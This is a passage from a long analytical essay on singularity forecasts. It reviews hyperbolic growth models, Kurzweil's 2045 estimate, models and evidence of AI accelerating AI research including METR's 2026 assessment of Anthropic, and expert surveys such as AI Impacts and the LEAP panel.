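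They knew that population growth had already slowed, but replied that no real system reaches infinity, because friction and finite size smooth out the final approach. A spinning coin, for example, wobbles faster and faster and then stops. On this view, the slowdown since 1970 was a sign that humanity had begun the transition to a new regime. But both acceleration and deceleration then count as support, so it is unclear what anyone should expect to see in 2052.

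Their stock-market forecast was easier to check. The curve had the Dow Jones reaching 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, three or four years later than forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson used a series of exponential curves, which don't reach infinity at a finite date. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so a mode a hundred times faster would double it in about eight weeks. Multiplying output by a few hundred takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the current pace, so Hanson thought the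 next mode might begin within a century.

He said that the data only "weakly" suggest this. Three modes have only two transitions between them, which is little evidence for a rule. Hanson's dates also varied. In a message of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the change within about 50 years and a doubling time of between one month and four years. His essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, put the change around 2150. There he argued that growth stays slow while people's impatience limits investment, and speeds up once technology offers returns so high that only the world's wealth limits investment.

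Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, improved the statistics by building random shocks into the growth process itself. Earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve and treated each deviation as a separate error, but a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. Roodman's approach gives a probability distribution of dates instead of a single date. Using world output since 10,000 BCE, he estimated e at 0.55 and got a median blow-up year of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes was about 10⁻⁶⁹.

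Roodman did not take that probability literally, since infinite output would violate the laws of physics. He treated the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the general historical pattern, to weigh against the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He thought the pattern could still point to a vast increase in output, most plausibly through AI, or to a collapse of the system. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, the simulated economy shot upward and then fell to zero.

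| Forecast | Data | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population | Infinite population | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Hanson, June 1998 message | World output | Much faster growth | Within about 50 years |
| Hanson, June 1998 essay | World output | Much faster growth | About 2150 |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001, simple curve | Population | Change of regime | 2078 |
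| Johansen and Sornette, 2001, with waves | Population | Change of regime | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman, 2020, data to 2000 | World output | Output explodes | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman, 2020, data to 2019 | World output | Output explodes | 2047 (median) |
| Roodman, 2020 | Population | Population explodes | 2175 (median) |

### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's date looks similar to Roodman's but comes from a different calculation. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he extended the trend in computing per dollar and chose a level to call the singularity. He estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain and rounded the world's population to 10¹⁰, which gives 10²⁶ for all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computers, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second every year, a billion times the capacity of all living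 people. He thought a change that large would be profound enough to qualify, so he set the date at 2045.

Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion, and requiring machines only to equal all human brains would make the date more than a decade earlier. The calculation covers only hardware, although Kurzweil argued separately that the software would be ready in time.

He assumed a much faster pace than the recent one and expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. In late 2026, $1,000 buys about 5.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so reaching 10²⁶ takes about 41 more doublings. To reach it by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double every five or six months. If it doubled every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for data-centre chips, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2096.

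### Objections to extending the curve

Many growth processes look exponential at first and then level off in an S-curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, among others, raised this objection to Kurzweil. The standard S-curve has the equation dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the growing quantity, r is its initial growth rate and K is its ceiling. When N is a hundredth of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, so early data are almost useless for estimating K.

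Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but replied that another takes over when it slows, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He counted five such technologies in computing since about 1900. The historical record supports him, but it doesn't guarantee a sixth technology or show how soon one would arrive. A ten-year gap between technologies would delay the forecast date by about ten years.

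Critics also question the data. Kurzweil supported his case with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, that arrive at ever shorter intervals. The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early milestones were chosen arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded with 15 lists by other people, which showed the same pattern. That deals with the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but all the compilers lived recently and presumably remembered more of the recent past.

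World output has a related problem, because nobody measured it in 10,000 BCE. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person then and filled in many later values by letting income rise in step with population, so part of the early output curve repeats the population curve. The population estimates aren't independent either, because historians have often copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman tested this by scaling the early numbers up and down in proportion to their uncertainty, and the median moved only between 2043 and 2050. Switching to another economist's estimates of early output made more difference, moving the median from 2031 to 2022 with data up to 2000. No explosion had occurred by the end of 2022.

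A comment in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently by Roodman, argues that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, "fits" the data if the forecaster attributes the remaining differences to error. A proper test needs a model of how the errors arise, but the commenter doubted that the historical data were good enough for such mathematics to add much to verbal argument.

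The recent data are much better, and they count against the curve. *Hyperbolic growth*, an archived blog post, lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. Roodman's figures show another doubling between 2000 and 2019. Doubling times must keep shrinking for growth to be hyperbolic, but they stopped shrinking half a century ago.

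Roodman's model shows the same break. Since 1960, output has fallen increasingly below the middle of the model's predicted range. World output grew by about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, the blow-up formula with e = 0.55 gives a date around 2069, ignoring random shocks. A blow-up in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019. The model's median date also recedes as data are added. It was 2031 for the series ending in 2000 and 2047 for the series ending in 2019, about 30 years away in both cases.

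He answers that economists have no good theory of why growth should stay steady. In standard models, growth stays steady only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth almost always accelerates or collapses. The steady growth of the past two centuries might then be a temporary departure from a longer pattern. This is a reasonable argument against treating continued 2.5% growth as a safe assumption, but it cannot support a date because we don't know how long the departure will last. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) question whether percentage growth is steady at all. They find that across countries and periods, productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly falls.

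In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. In his model, growth depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If production always needs some of both, a shortage of workers soon limits the gains from cheap computing, and growth stays moderate. If computers can easily replace workers, the economy can expand by adding machines alone, and growth accelerates. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and capital owners should receive a rising share of income. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the singularity about a century away at the earliest.

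These tests seriously weaken any date derived from a smooth curve, because a smooth acceleration should already be visible in the statistics. They are less useful for judging whether a sudden change will happen. Nordhaus measured how well past computers replaced workers, and software that could do most jobs would make that measurement obsolete.

*1960* (Alexander 2019) describes how such a change might revive the old pattern. More people once produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. This loop broke when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. If AI can do research, wealth can buy researchers directly and the loop can start again. The date would then depend on when AI becomes able to do research, and the history of population and output contains no information about that.

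## Singularity dates from models of AI doing AI research

Good argued in 1965 that machines better than people at designing machines would keep improving on themselves, which could cause such a sudden change. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress can become very slow even though every machine is cleverer than its maker. Forecasters now model both how much AI helps research and how much harder the research becomes.

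### The returns parameter

A basic model needs two quantities. Software efficiency, S, is how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Cumulative research input, R, is all the research effort that people and machines have put in so far. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once:

S ∝ R^r

Doubling the total research done so far makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

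Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research each month, but the next doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for all ten |
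|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 12 months | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI's research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. The growth equation is the same as in the population forecasts, with e = 1 − 1/r, so any r above 1 gives a date on which S becomes infinite. Real software would reach some physical limit first, but even ten doublings would be a roughly thousandfold gain.

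If r is below 1, AI research can't become a runaway loop on fixed chips, but progress could still be fast. AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips, and if research input grows by a steady percentage each year, software efficiency does too, whatever the value of r. A forecast of when AI will automate research therefore depends much less on r than a forecast of what happens afterwards.

### The AI Futures Model

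The best-known model of this kind, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. It is followed by a superhuman AI researcher, and then by AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The last is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

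The model simulates a feedback loop in which more effective compute produces a more capable AI, which can do a larger share of the coding at an AI company. Faster coding speeds up research, and research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute again. In a second phase, the AI's "research taste", its judgement of which experiments are worth running, rises above human level and speeds up research further.

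To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, the team has to decide how capable it must be. The team first measured capability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's measurements of time horizon go back several years, but nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing the parameter for this alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

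The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check than for METR's standard set. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as for METR's set.

In August 2026 the team added a method it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speedup is 2, and the excess over 1 is what the team assumes to grow exponentially:

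date = today + doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speedup's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
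| Speedup today of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Speedup today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Speedup of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The threshold, which nobody can observe yet, changes the forecast date by only a few months. Today's speedup from AI matters much more, and measurements of it conflict. According to the AI Futures Project, a METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's own staff estimated an average speedup of 4 times.

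The doubling time also relies on staff surveys. Seven months before the survey that gave 4, another had given 1.25, which implies a doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newer AI was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues. But the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, considered such survey results weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people have difficulty judging their own speedup.

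The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The team extrapolates this relationship and guesses how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose all the inputs, and the team acknowledged that its existing views may have unconsciously influenced those choices.

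### How the team's dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the team was forecasting a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Its model gave December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. The model that replaced it in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later. A significant reason was that the team now expected less speedup from AI in the years before full automation.

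| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

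Kokotajlo's dates for April come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland's from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish author. By November, all the authors expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This change is larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder.

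Much of the movement in both directions came from one input, the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. In 2025 the team pushed its dates back partly because it had lowered this estimate. In November 2026 it brought them forward mainly because METR had estimated the speedup at one company, and the figure was much higher than expected.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

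METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals and checkable results.

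The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives these figures:

| Estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
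| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at the company described early signs that this might change soon.

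Outsiders cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

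Despite the redactions, anyone can look for the doubled pace in the scores of published models, although the estimate also relies on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. But the 80% is based on METR's judgement, and according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement.

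Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

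### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Progress is roughly 1.9 times its old rate, and AI's 80% share of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. In their August forecasts, even Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance that the speedup would reach 1.7 by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

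The size of the surprise depends on which of METR's estimates is right. With its estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same arithmetic gives an AI speedup of only about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. METR offered two explanations for its lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the acceleration is a measurement error.

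The team then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
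| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These methods agree partly because they share evidence, most of it from one company. A further problem with the last method is that it keeps only the small fraction of simulations that match an observed speedup, which was very unlikely under the model. In the typical simulation it keeps, AI already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the speedup came from something the model leaves out, these simulations match it for the wrong reason, and their dates are weak evidence. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The team looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

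In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought the team had moved them somewhat too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by a factor of about 10. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour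 has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 12, which fits. Tadepalli thinks this figure is far too high. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He doubts its researchers would agree to that trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

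OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model instead of with no AI, so the 1.3 excludes any help the older model gave. Even so, 1.3 is very far from 12. Asking people what they would give up seems more reliable than asking how many times faster they feel, because someone who saves four days on one task can easily assume the same speedup across their whole job.

Tadepalli's alternative explanation for the speedup is that computing power for experiments grew faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling experimental compute above its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. If AI made a company's researchers more productive, the company would also have good reason to buy them more experimental compute. AI would then still be part of the cause, but a speedup that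 depends on extra chips is weaker evidence for a loop that runs on software alone.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the critic of Cotra's 2020 model suggested another cause for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that change. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be the same one-off gain, arriving a year later.

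METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025 is partly compatible with this, but a one-off gain would leave progress at its new, faster rate, while a growing contribution from AI should speed it up further. Another year of scores should help distinguish the two explanations, although Anthropic's benchmarks are getting too easy to measure its best models well.

### Computing power for experiments

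The analysis of the returns parameter, r, assumed that doubling AI labour doubles research output. But research also requires experiments, which use chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling labour without adding chips multiplies research output by the square root of two, an increase of only 41%. If research output grows as labour to the power a, progress accelerates only when r × a is greater than 1. In the equal case, a is 0.5, so r has to exceed 2.

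This condition is hard to meet in Kwa's model. His ranges imply an r between 1 and 3.3 and a power for labour of at most 0.35. Even at 0.35, a software-only explosion requires an r above 2.9. He calls these ranges "basically educated guesses", so they cannot rule out an explosion, but they show that someone can expect rapid automation and still doubt that it would lead to an explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

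Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three steps. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research, and the research has to make AI more capable. The Anthropic evidence made him much more confident in the first step and slightly more confident in the third.

Davidson changed his mind only a little about the second step, where computing power is the constraint. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that scarce compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in larger training runs, which AI labour cannot provide. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted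 the analysis. Davidson concluded that an explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way", and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

### Tasks that resist automation

A related objection is that the work AI cannot do will hold back everything else. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people must do the rest, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out the gain from speeding up part of a program. Automating half the tasks doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating the last few per cent adds the most speed.

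Kwa built his model around this objection. In his model, AI never automates all the tasks, automated tasks cannot replace the remaining ones, and each capability gain automates a shrinking share of the total. He assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute must grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. At his January 2026 growth rates of 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold a year for computing power, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. His simulations, which slow the growth in computing power after 2029, reach 99% in 2032 at the median. By 2035, most of them produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as at the start.

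In Kwa's model, growth in computing power and the workforce keeps progress going, and automation adds to it. This does not require a self-sustaining explosion. Within his ranges, if the supply of chips is fixed, AI's help never grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. The objection therefore moves the date for nearly complete automation from 2027 to the early 2030s, unless the remaining tasks are much harder than Kwa assumed. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His evidence does not support that much confidence. He spent about 15 hours on the model and could not test it on past data because AI automated very little research before 2025.

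Redwood Research's figures suggest which tasks AI will take longest to automate. AI has advanced furthest on work that a program can check easily, because developers can train it on such work by trial and error. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, and the result may take months to appear. METR's estimate is limited as evidence about this kind of work, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks.

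### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. The later stages depend on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require proof of safety.

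The usual reply is that AI research avoids most of these delays. AI companies write the software, employ the people who use it and can change their working methods within weeks, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive while hospitals and courts still work much as before. Revenue growth also suggests that some customers are adopting AI quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the AI Futures Project expects this to slow and uses five- to sevenfold growth in its revenue method.

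The reply works for milestones inside an AI company. It is weaker for AI that outperforms experts in every field, because data from outside AI research may be hard to collect. According to Tadepalli, people who expect later dates usually raise this objection. The reply is weaker still for any date that depends on the whole economy, because even a loop that begins with software would eventually need more chips and power stations, and people would have to build most of them at first.

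## Dates given by surveys and expert panels

Instead of relying on a model, a forecaster can ask many people for dates and combine the answers. The forecaster has to choose whom to ask, which event to describe, how to phrase the question and how to summarise the replies. Any of these choices can shift the result by years, and changing the description of the event alone has shifted it by almost seventy years.

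*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, questioning AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How AI Impacts produces a date

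*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. For each milestone, the survey gave half the respondents the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and they estimated the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. It gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and they estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by each date.

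A respondent might answer 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The team fitted a smooth, lopsided curve called a gamma distribution to such answers to get the person's probability for every year, then averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The group's "median date" is the year when that average reaches 50%, so a median of 2047 does not mean that half the researchers named an earlier year.

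Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few enormous answers can distort the mean. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that one question had a median answer of 20 years but a mean of 1,310. He also found that a gamma curve fitted to a respondent's three points often misses one of them. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, using curves that pass through every point hardly changed the group's date.

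| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT was launched. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037.

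### Why tasks and occupations are 69 years apart

The first milestone is the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is the point when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The forecast dates for the two milestones have been more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it, because an occupation consists of tasks.

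Two proposed explanations work only if many respondents overlooked the survey's instructions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour requires companies to deploy AI as well as developers to build it, but both definitions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines surpassed them at everything. But both definitions also exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

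The questions also differed in what came before them. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, the people asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

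That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appears even with a single job. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. In Adamczewski's figures, the median chances of AI being able to do every task, including those in AI research, were 10% and 30% for the same dates. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but groups drawn at random from the same researchers should not differ this much. Respondents seem to expect automation later when they think about a particular job than when they think about tasks in general. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

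Averaging the curves, as the team did, widens the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Among people who named years, the median answer for an even chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, a gap of 50 years instead of 69. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for occupations in the 2016 survey was 100 years, or 2116, whereas averaging the curves gave 2136.

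The averaged date for occupations also represents few people's opinion. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so an average of 50% mostly means that the two groups are about equally large.

He proposed treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. He also used the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

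The choice between the two published dates matters because readers mostly see only one. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The statement "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore misleading about the survey, because it accurately reports the answers to one question but omits the date for occupations.

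### Naming a year or naming a probability

The forecast date also depends on the format of the question. For machines that can do every task, the answers from people who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while the answers from people who named probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

In the raw answers too, the median respondent who named years put the 50% chance 20 years away, while the median for those who named probabilities was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Naming probabilities also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect is not an accident of one sample.

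No one has established the cause. One possibility is that people asked how many years it will take to reach a 50% probability assume the event will happen, while people asked to fill in a probability are more likely to doubt it. In the version about occupations, the median probability for the next ten years was zero.

The survey also provided a third way to derive a date, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median time to human level would be 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from asking directly about tasks, and far from the 93 years for occupations. The projection supports the earlier date only weakly, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and because most respondents thought that progress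 had been speeding up.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after machines could do every task, which comes closer to a forecast of the singularity. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. So the typical researcher thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but only after years or decades.

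AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 respondents. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. Most writers, including Sarma and colleagues in 2026, still quote the 2023 figures. Those figures record what researchers thought three years ago, before AI companies introduced models trained to reason at length.

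### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. It questions the same people every month, rather than inviting thousands of authors once. At launch, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the public.

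Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wave of questions that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
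- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article gives a stricter definition, requiring the system to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster using this definition should give a somewhat later date.

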